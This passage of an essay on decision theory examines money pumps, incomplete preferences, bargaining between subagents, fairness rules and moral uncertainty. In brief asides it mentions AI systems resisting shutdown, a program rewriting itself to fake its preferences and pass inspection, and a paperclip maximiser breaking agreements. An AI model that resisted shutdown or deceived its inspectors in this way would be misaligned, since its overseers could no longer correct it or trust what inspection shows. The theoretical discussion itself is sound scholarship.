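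On his alternative, the agent considers every outcome it could reach. If it knows it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it makes at least the first swap, because staying with mushroom is worse than an outcome it could have reached. It may then keep the anchovy or swap it for pepperoni, since its preferences don't rank those two.

Such an agent needs a further safeguard. If it swaps freely wherever it has a gap, a broker can lead it to swap pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom, which both David and John like less than pepperoni. Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, the agent refuses the mushroom because it has already given up the pepperoni.

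This rule is a kind of plan, but it requires less of the agent than resolute choice, under which Alice and Bob went to a city they no longer ranked first. Thornley's agent has no preference between anchovy and mushroom, so refusing the mushroom doesn't conflict with its preferences. He argues that this holds generally if the agent's preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers. The rule could conflict with a preference only if one remaining option were worse than something the agent had turned down and the other were worse still. An agent that looked ahead wouldn't have turned down something better than both.

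One reader objected that the rule makes an agent gradually complete its preferences. This objection seems too strong, because the rule excludes only options that are worse than one the agent has rejected. An agent that has swapped mushroom for anchovy can still swap back.

Thornley also presents a dilemma. An agent that looks ahead can use his rule and doesn't need the contract, while one that doesn't look ahead never notices what it is missing and so has no reason to sign. Wentworth and Lorell had partly anticipated this, suggesting that a designer or evolution might shape an agent's preferences before it begins trading short-sightedly. Thornley accepts that but considers it a different claim. Whether this shaping helps also depends on which offers are likely. Suppose an agent has a gap between A and B, and after its first choice it is equally likely to be offered a swap of A for something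 slightly better than A, or of B for something slightly better than B. An agent that always picks A will miss the improvement half the time, as will one that always picks B, so filling the gap gains nothing.

This answers the claim that only a utility maximiser can avoid losing out. Thornley has a practical interest in this because he has proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. But his rule protects the agent as a whole by taking away John's veto. If they swap mushroom for anchovy and stop there, John's utility falls from 2 to 1. One person with mixed feelings about toppings may not mind that, but if John and David are two people, John has to rely on David or on luck to get from anchovy to pepperoni.

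### Does a market act like one agent?

Wentworth's interest in the question began with financial markets. Every trade needs the consent of everyone involved, so a market resembles a committee in which each member can veto trades of their own property. *Why Subagents?* argues that a market can lack a utility function, because its behaviour depends on how its wealth is distributed, and still be impossible to exploit.

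Suppose Ravi always spends two thirds of his wealth on tea and a third on coffee, while Sara does the reverse. Together they own equal amounts of tea and coffee. If Ravi has 80% of the wealth, a kilo of tea is worth 1.5 kilos of coffee, and they will trade a little of their coffee to an outsider for the same weight of tea. If Sara has 80%, a kilo of tea is worth only two thirds of a kilo of coffee, and they will refuse that trade. They hold the same stock of goods in both cases, so no utility function over the stock explains both choices.

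One reply is that this argument looks at the wrong outcomes. Ravi and Sara might together have consistent preferences about who owns what, even if they have none about the total stock. But their preferences would still have gaps, because neither will give the other anything without getting something in return, so they turn down deals like the outsider's coin toss. Contracts made in advance could fill those gaps too.

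*Why Not Subagents?* uses this to challenge economists, most of whom deny that real markets behave like a single agent. If they are right, it argues, market participants are missing gains they would all welcome, and a third party could earn a share of those gains by arranging the missing contracts.

A third possibility is that the missing contracts take more effort to arrange than they are worth. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their argument assumes shared beliefs about future offers. If David expects many chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni and John expects few, there may be no odds that both find attractive, though bets between them might help. They also acknowledge that bargaining can break down. A contract is also useless if the signers lie about what they want or break their promises.

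### Lies and broken promises

Richard Ngo's work on coalitional agency starts from these difficulties. In his example, two agents each value cake in proportion to how much they get. If they merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, it will give every cake to whichever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, it will be indifferent to how the cakes are divided, and the smallest incentive could lead it to give them all to one side. The two could toss a coin for the cakes, but a weighted sum never ranks a coin toss above both of its outcomes, and the loser would be tempted to back out.

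Critics answered that Gail and Hugo have less to complain about than it seems. Someone who values cake in proportion to its amount doesn't mind risk. Suppose that each week's ingredients make 12 cakes for one of them or 8 for the other, and each is equally likely to be the one who could get 12. If they always halve the ingredients, each expects 5 cakes a week. If all the ingredients go to whoever could get 12 that week, as happens under equal weights, each expects 6. And if a second cake is worth less to them than the first, equal weights can produce an equal division.

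Another critic argued that two agents who merge will want an efficient result, and that an efficient result maximises some weighted sum, as we saw with the supporting weights for Alice and Bob. On this view, fair bargaining determines the weights, and the agents need to draw lots only when several results tie.

Ngo agrees with the mathematics but thinks the idealisation hides the problem. Gail and Hugo can't read each other's utilities, so they have to ask. Suppose each values a share *s* of a cake at √*s*, and they have agreed to maximise the sum of the utilities they report. Each gets half if both are honest, but Gail gets 80% if she claims that her utility is 2√*s*. Rescaling everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1 would stop this lie from working, but a bargainer can also lie about aversion to risk, as the candidate country showed in the tariff negotiations.

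Broken promises are a separate problem. One commenter suggested that two programs could merge by jointly building a successor, watching each other throughout, and then shutting themselves down. The loser of a coin toss could then no longer back out. Ngo replied that this works best when the programs' utilities are explicit, and that it may not prevent lying even then. A program that pretends to be furious unless it gets cake could rewrite itself to really be furious without cake, and then pass any inspection.

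Ngo therefore thinks that a coalition should look for incentive-compatible procedures, which are ones that each member does best by following. His model is "I cut, you choose", in which Gail cuts the cake in two and Hugo takes the piece he prefers. Hugo gains nothing by lying, and Gail can guarantee herself half by her own standards, whatever Hugo wants. Subagents can also agree on a procedure without listing every situation they may meet, which a complete policy would require.

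But even this procedure can be wasteful. Suppose half of the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla, Gail likes only chocolate, and Hugo likes both equally. If Gail knows nothing about his tastes, she plays safe by halving both flavours, so she gets only half of the chocolate, although Hugo would have been just as happy with all the vanilla. A caterer could then offer Gail most of the chocolate and Hugo the vanilla with a sliver of chocolate, and keep the rest. Both would accept, although they could have kept the whole cake by swapping flavours with each other. If Gail knows Hugo's tastes, she can keep almost all the chocolate by cutting the cake so that he just prefers the vanilla piece. This avoids the waste but gives her nearly all the benefit.

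Some of the other procedures Ngo lists, such as letting a randomly chosen subagent make each decision, bring back the problem of separate decisions. Suppose Dan, Eve and Finn draw lots every time the broker makes an offer, and the winner considers only the switch being offered. Two of the three want each switch in the cycle, so the broker has to make each offer about one and a half times on average. They eventually end up back at the coast with $60 less. They would have been safe if they had drawn lots once and let the winner answer all the offers.

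Ngo acknowledges that two partners who are each responsible for different decisions may act inconsistently. It would be more efficient for one to decide everything while taking the other's interests into account, but few people would trust a partner with that much power. He compares this to how countries tolerate the inefficiency of democratic competition. So the procedures that best protect subagents from one another may leave the whole agent more exposed to exploitation by an outsider.

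### What it costs to resist an unfair offer

Honest subagents can also disagree about what is fair. Suppose Hugo proposes a division of $10 and Gail accepts or refuses. If she refuses, both get nothing. Gail thinks $5 each is fair, but Hugo offers her $4.

Arbital's reference page *Ultimatum Game* explains why neither simple response works. If Gail accepts any offer and Hugo can predict this, he will offer her as little as he can. If she refuses everything below $5 and Hugo offers $4.99 because he thinks that is fair, they will both get nothing.

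Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a middle way in 2013, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. One should accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than in the bargain one considers fair. In his example, two players get 8 each without an agreement. The first player thinks a fair agreement gives 12 to each, while the second thinks it gives 11 to the first and 13 to himself. The first player should refuse the second's terms, because accepting them would reward people for adopting self-serving ideas of fairness. But he may accept 10 for himself and 11 for the other player, who then gets less than the 12 he would have had on the first player's terms.

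With $10, Gail can apply the rule by accepting an unfair offer only some of the time. Arbital suggests that she accept an offer of *q* dollars below $5 with probability

(5/(10 − *q*))^1.01.

An offer of $4 then has a slightly less than 5/6 chance of being accepted, so Hugo expects slightly less than the $5 he could have had by offering an equal split.

| Hugo offers | Chance that Gail accepts | Hugo expects | Gail expects | Expected waste |
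|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $4 | 0.832 | $4.99 | $3.33 | $1.68 |
| $3 | 0.712 | $4.98 | $2.14 | $2.88 |
| $2 | 0.622 | $4.98 | $1.24 | $3.78 |

Hugo loses only a cent or two by making an unfair offer. His loss is deliberately small because, as *Probabilistic Negotiation* observes in a retelling of the rule, he may have made an honest mistake. But Gail loses much more and bears most of the waste.

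In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed that each side should get what the other considers fair for them. Hugo would get $5 and Gail $4, so they would waste only $1. But Hugo gets $5 whatever he says about Gail, so he could threaten to name $2 for her instead of $4 at no cost to himself. Under Yudkowsky's rule, he always loses some money by being less generous.

Garrabrant generalized the idea in *Cooperative Oracles* (2017). Each player has a "fair set", the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. The players choose an outcome that all consider fair and that no other such outcome improves on for everyone. Garrabrant proves that such an outcome always exists if the fair sets meet a continuity condition. This condition implies that each player has some acceptable response to whatever the others do.

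One of his examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player chooses a probability of cooperating. Both get 1 if both always cooperate. But each player thinks he should have to cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always does, which would give him 1.1 and the other 0.8. If he gets less than 1.1, he insists that the other's payoff fall below 0.8 by at least a tenth of his own shortfall. The best outcome that both accept is for each to cooperate about 77% of the time and get 0.77. The players are equally demanding and get equal payoffs, but each gets almost a quarter less than if both always cooperated.

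The fair sets protect only players who object. Garrabrant notes that players may find it fair to exploit others. In another example, one player always cooperates and accepts whatever the other does. If the other player objects only to being exploited himself, any probability of his cooperating meets the definition, and the procedure picks one arbitrarily.

### Who could collect the waste?

Gail's rule alone doesn't cause a sure loss, because she usually accepts Hugo's $4 offer and the two of them then keep the full $10. But an outsider who knows both of their plans can turn the expected waste into a certain profit. Before Gail randomly decides whether to accept, the outsider offers to take the $10, pay her $3.50, and pay Hugo a fraction of a cent more than the $4.99 he expects. If Gail and Hugo care only about expected money, they both prefer this to the lottery, and the outsider keeps about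 $1.50.

Gail has no reason to object on grounds of fairness. Hugo still gets less than $5, so he gains nothing by making an unfair offer. Her rule requires only that the unfair bargain cost him money, whether that money disappears or goes to an outsider.

Whether this counts as outside exploitation depends on what we compare it with. Gail and Hugo are better off than if they had refused the outsider. But they started with $10 and took a sure loss of $1.50, and both would have preferred to divide the money themselves, with $5.50 for Hugo and $4.50 for Gail. If that division was available, they have fallen for a money pump. Gail could say that it wasn't available, because accepting it would have encouraged Hugo and others to make unfair offers. David and John could say the same about the two free swaps, since neither could trust the other to complete them. But the result about policies assumed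 that an agent can carry out any plan it chooses, and such an agent would never accept the outsider's terms.

Gail and Hugo can't solve the problem by putting the money in a joint fund whenever she refuses. If they benefit equally from the fund, Hugo gets $6 when she accepts and the equivalent of $5 when she refuses, so an unfair offer never costs him anything. To deter him, they have to put the money somewhere that doesn't benefit him.

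The outsider would find it harder to profit from Garrabrant's two players. Suppose he offers to make them both cooperate fully, pay each of them the equivalent of 0.78, and keep the rest. If they judge this by their usual standards, each will refuse, because a player who gets 0.78 accepts a deal only if the other gets at most 0.768. They are safe from the outsider, but only because they turn down an offer that would have made both of them better off.

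## What would a formal account of internal fairness have to specify?

Alice and Bob end up in different cities depending on which fairness rule they use and the baseline for measuring their gains. Anyone proving that fairness protects an agent would have to specify in advance which parts the agent has, how to compare the parts' gains, what each part gets without an agreement, when to judge fairness, and which plans to compare. If any of these can change while the agent is trading, an outsider can make money from the change.

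### Counting the parts

The Nash rule gives Atlanta a chance of 0.25 if Alice and Bob count once each. Suppose Alice has two reasons for preferring Atlanta, its warm winters and a sister who lives there, and the couple count each reason as a separate part with all of Alice's utilities. The rule then maximises

(0.5 + 0.5*p*)² × (0.3 − 0.2*p*),

and the chance of Atlanta rises to 2/3, although neither partner's preferences have changed.

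A broker can exploit a couple if the weight they give each partner changes from day to day. Suppose they must choose one city and have booked Boston. On a day when Alice counts twice, Boston scores 0.5² × 0.3 = 0.075. Atlanta scores 0.99² × 0.09 ≈ 0.088 after each partner pays a fee of 0.01, so they pay to switch. On a day when Alice counts once, Atlanta scores 0.089 and Boston scores 0.48 × 0.28 ≈ 0.134 after a second fee, so they pay to switch back.

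Identical copies don't change the result if they share a fixed weight. If Alice's two parts have a weight of 1/4 each and Bob has 1/2, the weighted Nash rule again gives Atlanta a chance of 0.25, because *x*^(1/4) × *x*^(1/4) = *x*^(1/2). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, count this as an advantage of the rule. They consider someone who is unsure which moral theory is true, and treat the theories as bargainers weighted by the person's credence in each. Under the simpler rule of following whichever theory has the highest credence, someone with 60% credence in one theory and 40% in another would change sides on noticing that the first theory comes in two versions with 30% each.

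Weights don't determine what the parts are, though, and parts are rarely identical. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) studies what happens when an agent splits into parts that differ. It represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. A high probability means that the agent both expects and favours an outcome, and the agent's welfare from the outcome is the logarithm of that probability. Agents combine by geometric pooling, the method that let Lena and Max keep an equal say.

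Pooling is consistent under splitting. A group's pool stays the same if we replace one member with several parts whose weights add up to the member's weight and whose own pool reproduces the member. The proof works like the calculation with Alice's copies, since the exponents add up.

But a gain to the whole member may not reach its parts. Suppose Ruth and Sam are choosing between dinner, dancing and chess. Ruth's probabilities are 80%, 19% and 1%, and Sam's are 80%, 1% and 19%. With equal weights, their pool gives dinner 90% and each of the others 5%. We can split Ruth into two equally weighted wishes that pool back to her exactly:

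| | Dinner | Dancing | Chess | Welfare acting by itself | Welfare if Ruth acts alone | Welfare if Ruth joins Sam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 80% | 19% | 1% | −0.54 | −0.54 | −0.51 |
| Her wish to dance | 31.5% | 67.3% | 1.2% | −0.68 | −1.04 | −1.28 |
| Her wish to dine | 97.0% | 2.6% | 0.4% | −0.15 | −0.78 | −0.48 |

Ruth gains from joining Sam because her favourite outcome becomes more likely. Lee and colleagues would compare the result for each of Ruth's wishes with the result expected if that wish acted alone, and by that standard both wishes lose. So an arrangement can benefit Ruth and Sam while leaving every part of Ruth worse off by this standard.

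We can't tell from Ruth's behaviour whether this is the right way to divide her. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent that gives every outcome some probability can be the pool of any number of different parts. Many lists of parts therefore fit the same behaviour, and an agent may be fair to the parts on one list and unfair to those on another. A formal account would need either other evidence about the parts, such as how a brain or a program produces its choices, or a claim that the agent is fair under every reasonable division.

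### Comparing their gains

Once we have a list of parts, a rule that adds up their gains needs a common scale, which is difficult to find even within one person. In the literature on moral uncertainty, the most popular proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, the sum of how strongly each theory favours an act, weighted by the person's credence in that theory. But Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, point out that some theories don't share categories. Absolutist deontology divides acts into the permitted and the forbidden, while scalar utilitarianism only ranks outcomes as better or worse. It is hard to see how many units on one scale would equal a unit on the other.

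Rescaling every part's utility to run from 0 to 1 provides a common scale, but as Detroit showed for Alice and Bob, a hopeless option can then affect the choice between good ones. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker who is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans:

| Proposal | All creatures | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
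| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine experiments on rats | −50 | 0 |

Suppose he has equal credence in both theories. Without the rat experiments, eradicating the disease has a scaled sum of 1.4 and the other two proposals have 1 each. Adding the rat experiments makes the first theory's scale run from −50 to 20, which leaves almost no difference between the good proposals on that scale. Cash now scores 1.86 and eradication 1.83. Someone could submit the rat proposal, charge the grant-maker a small fee to switch from eradication to cash, withdraw the proposal, and charge him again to switch back.

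The Nash rule needs no common scale, but it needs a disagreement point. If that point is the worst available result for each theory, adding an option can still change which one wins. Without the rat experiments, the disagreement point is 10 for the first theory and 0 for the second, and eradication wins with 5 × 9 = 45 while the others score 0. With them, the first theory's worst result falls to −50, and cash wins with 60 × 10 = 600 against eradication's 65 × 9 = 585. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring inefficient options when setting the disagreement point. The same remedy works for the scaled sum, so they consider the two approaches about equally good in this respect.

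### When a part can't leave

For Alice and Bob, the disagreement point could be what happens if they separate. Ruth's wish to dance has no such alternative because it can't act by itself, although in the table it would do best that way. If we compare Ruth alone with Ruth joined to Sam, her wish to dine gains and her wish to dance loses. This comparison and the standard that Lee and colleagues use therefore give different answers about whether the arrangement benefits her wish to dine.

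Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the worst available result, doing nothing, and drawing lots for complete control, with each theory's chance equal to its weight. They don't find any of these uniquely compelling.

A badly chosen disagreement point can give all the power to a part with very little weight. Suppose one theory has 99% of the weight and assigns 1 to its preferred option and 0 to the alternative, while a second theory has 1% of the weight and assigns the reverse. If disagreement is worth 0 to the second theory but −1,000 to the first, the weighted Nash rule selects the second theory's preferred option. Both options are so much better than disagreement for the first theory that getting its preferred one would raise its gain by only 0.1%.

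Kaczmarek and colleagues take their disagreement point from property rights. Each theory owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in it, and can spend that share as it likes. The theories trade only if all of them benefit. In one of their examples, a donor splits their credence equally between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If each theory spent its half, the two donations would cancel out, so both theories agree to give everything to a malaria charity that each considers second best.

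We can apply this to Garrabrant's person who is two-thirds world-saver and one-third game-player, treating the wish to play as a single part. If each wish used its share of the time in all five worlds, the total good done would be 10 and the total time for games 5/3. They can both do better by trading, since an hour of work achieves more in the later worlds. The unweighted Nash rule, measured from these shares, gives games all the time in worlds 1 and 2 and a sixth of it in world 3. That raises the two totals to 11.5 and about 2.17. (The weighted rule measured from zero gave 12 and 2.)

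Shares work badly for things that can't usefully be divided. In another of their examples, a flood threatens giraffes in one mineshaft and canaries in another, and there is time to block only one shaft fully. If two theories each used half the bricks, both shafts would be partly blocked and all the animals would die. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore suggest giving each theory a lottery ticket for control of the whole decision. Each shaft then has an even chance of being blocked, but the theories can agree to leave both open instead, which saves 60% of the animals in each.

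Property rights give a subagent a fallback without assuming that it could leave. In a market, someone enforces these rights, but within a person it is unclear why a wish with a third of the weight should have a right to a third of their time.

### The moment of judgement and the range of plans

Suppose someone has equal credence in two moral theories, one on which only poverty matters and one on which only animals matter. He can split his budget equally between two charities, one for each cause, or toss a coin and give everything to one of them. If the value of a donation on each theory is proportional to its size, and we measure from the worst result for each theory, both plans have a Nash score of ½ × ½ = ¼. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this tie a weakness of the rule, because they doubt that people who want to split a budget would be just as happy to toss a coin for it.

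A broker can also exploit the tie if the donor judges fairness both before and after the toss. The broker pays him a cent to use the coin. After it lands, one theory gets the whole budget and the other gets nothing, so the score is zero. The donor would now pay almost any fee to divide what is left, though he could have divided the whole budget for free before the toss. To avoid this loss, he needs to judge his plans at a fixed time, as the resolute couple do.

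The range of plans matters too. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who has two decisions to make. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can donate to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory that cares mostly about the donation and a common-sense theory that cares mostly about not killing. In this table, the utilitarian value comes first:

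| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny decides the questions separately by the Nash rule, measuring from the worst result under each theory, she tosses a coin for each question. All four results are then equally likely, and the expected value is 0 under both theories. If she decides the questions together, she lets the two die and reduces extinction risk, which is worth 9 under both theories. An outsider could therefore charge her a large fee to settle both questions in a single agreement, which she could have done for nothing. Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids this problem as long as the two issues are separate under every theory.

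Treating a whole life as one decision would be fairer to the theories, but nobody can do it. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose comparing only the plans that a person can decide on now. Jenny can easily consider four combinations, so she should make those decisions together. The advice is sensible, but it limits the protection fairness can offer. The proof about efficiency and commitment covers only the policies an agent compares, so an outsider can wait and exploit the connections between decisions that Jenny couldn't consider together.

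In a 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, partly because of this problem. Their published version, as quoted by Kaczmarek and colleagues, describes bargaining as neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

### Honour among thieves

Even if a formal account specifies all these details, a fair agent can abandon its plan and pay a broker. This reduces the original idea to the claim that fairness may make the subagents willing to keep a policy that protects them.

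This idea is much older than decision theory. In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus claims that injustice is stronger than justice. Socrates asks him whether a gang of thieves could carry out a crime if they wronged one another, and he admits that they couldn't, because they would hate and fight each other. Socrates argues that injustice has the same effect within one person, making him divided, unable to act, and an enemy to himself as well as to just people.

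The argument concerns whether a group can act together, but a group that acts together can still act foolishly. The three siblings with the holiday fund get along well even as their votes lead them back to the coast. The thieves also don't seem to need equal shares. A captain who took half the loot might keep his gang together if the others still expected to get more than they could steal without him.

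Plato's own account of justice in the soul, later in the *Republic*, isn't egalitarian either, since each part does its own work and reason rules. Korsgaard (1999), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, holds that this kind of justice makes a person a unified agent. She contrasts this "Constitutional Model" of the soul with the "Combat Model" she finds in Hume, in which reason and passion are independent sources of motivation. The Nash rule is closer to the Combat Model, since it divides gains between parties who each want as much as they can get.

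On Korsgaard's view, a good action is one that a person chooses in a way that unifies them. This ties justice to unity, perhaps too closely for the claim about Dutch books. If an arrangement counts as just only when it unifies the agent, it is true by definition that justice keeps agents unified, so we can't discover it. A testable claim needs a measure of fairness that is defined without reference to unity.

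### A conjecture about keeping plans

Suppose we have fixed the parts and their weights, the disagreement point, the starting time and the set of policies, along with a fairness rule that selects an efficient policy. Two more definitions are needed:

- A part's *temptation* in a situation is the utility it expects from breaking the policy there, minus the utility it expects from carrying on.
- A part's *restraint* under a policy is the largest temptation that it will resist.

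The conjecture is that a part facing the same temptation under two efficient policies will show more restraint under the one the fairness rule selects.

If no temptation exceeds a part's restraint, the agent carries out its policy, and the earlier proof rules out a sure loss from any offers that the policies covered. Only the claim about restraint is uncertain. It is false of Wei Dai's system that cares only about paperclips, which has no restraint under any policy and will break an agreement whenever it expects to get more paperclips by doing so. It could be true of people, and of parts of people if those resemble people in this respect.

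We can test this conjecture with Alice and Bob. Suppose they planned to move to California if Bob got the job and to Atlanta otherwise, and he didn't get it. Moving to Boston instead would raise his utility from 0.1 to 0.3, so his temptation is 0.2. If the chance of the job was 80%, the Nash rule selects this plan over the one with Boston in place of Atlanta. If the chance was 5%, it selects the Boston plan, though the Atlanta plan is still efficient. Bob faces the same choice between Atlanta and Boston in both cases. If the conjecture is right, he will be more willing to go to Atlanta after losing an 80% chance of California than after losing a 5% chance.

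The evidence that Trautmann and Wakker discussed gives some reason for doubt. People seemed to care about fair processes mostly in advance and about fair outcomes mostly afterwards. If Bob is like that, he won't care about the chance he has lost, and he will want to go to Boston in both cases.

### Other ways to hold the parts together

Whether a plan is fair is a separate question from whether it leaves each part better off than it would be without an agreement. Suppose the only way to break the plan is to separate, which is worth 0 to both partners. Bob will then stay with Alice even if she insists on Atlanta after he gets the job, because staying is still worth 0.1 to him, so the plan is stable even though it is unfair. A fair plan can also be unstable. Tossing a coin between Atlanta and Boston gives both partners the same chance of their favourite city and gives Bob an expected 0.2, but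 he would refuse it if he could get 0.25 by living alone.

Lee and colleagues prove that some groups cannot meet this condition, because at least one member loses by joining the pool whatever positive weights the group uses. With only two outcomes, this happens for any two agents with different probabilities. If Ruth gave dinner 80% and dancing 20%, and Sam gave them 90% and 10%, their pool would give dinner a probability between 80% and 90%, so Ruth would gain and Sam would lose.

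With three or more parts, we could also require that no group of them can do better by leaving together. Economists call the set of arrangements that meet this condition the core. Suppose a captain, a locksmith and a lookout can steal 120 coins together. The captain and the locksmith could steal 100 without the lookout, but no other pair, and no thief alone, could steal anything. If each thief's baseline is zero, the Nash rule gives each of them 40. The captain and the locksmith then get 80 between them, so they would rather leave the lookout behind and steal 100. The core includes an arrangement in which the captain takes 100, the lookout 20 and the locksmith nothing, because the locksmith can't steal anything without the captain.

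The core can also be empty. If any two of the thieves could steal 90 coins, every pair would need at least 90 to stay. That would take 135 coins in total, but there are only 120. Applying the core to one person is harder, because we would need to know what each group of wishes could achieve without the others.

A weaker requirement is that nobody can later propose a change that every part would welcome. Any efficient policy meets it, as long as the parts keep their utilities and update by Bayes' rule. If all the parts preferred a change in some situation that each thought possible, including it in the original plan would have raised every part's expected utility, so the plan wouldn't have been efficient. The requirement therefore adds nothing to efficiency, and it doesn't depend on fairness. For example, always moving to Atlanta meets it, because any change would make Alice worse off.

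It can protect the couple if they also agree that only a unanimous vote may change the plan. When the broker offers to move them from Atlanta to Boston, Alice votes against it and the broker earns nothing. But Bob is still tempted, so the couple still need him to respect her vote or someone to enforce it.

Concern for fairness can even make an agreement less stable in this sense. Gail sometimes refuses Hugo's offer of $4 because she considers $5 fair. Once she has refused, both would prefer that she go back and accept. If she allowed herself to do this, Hugo could expect to keep $6 every time, and her refusals would no longer deter him from making unfair offers.
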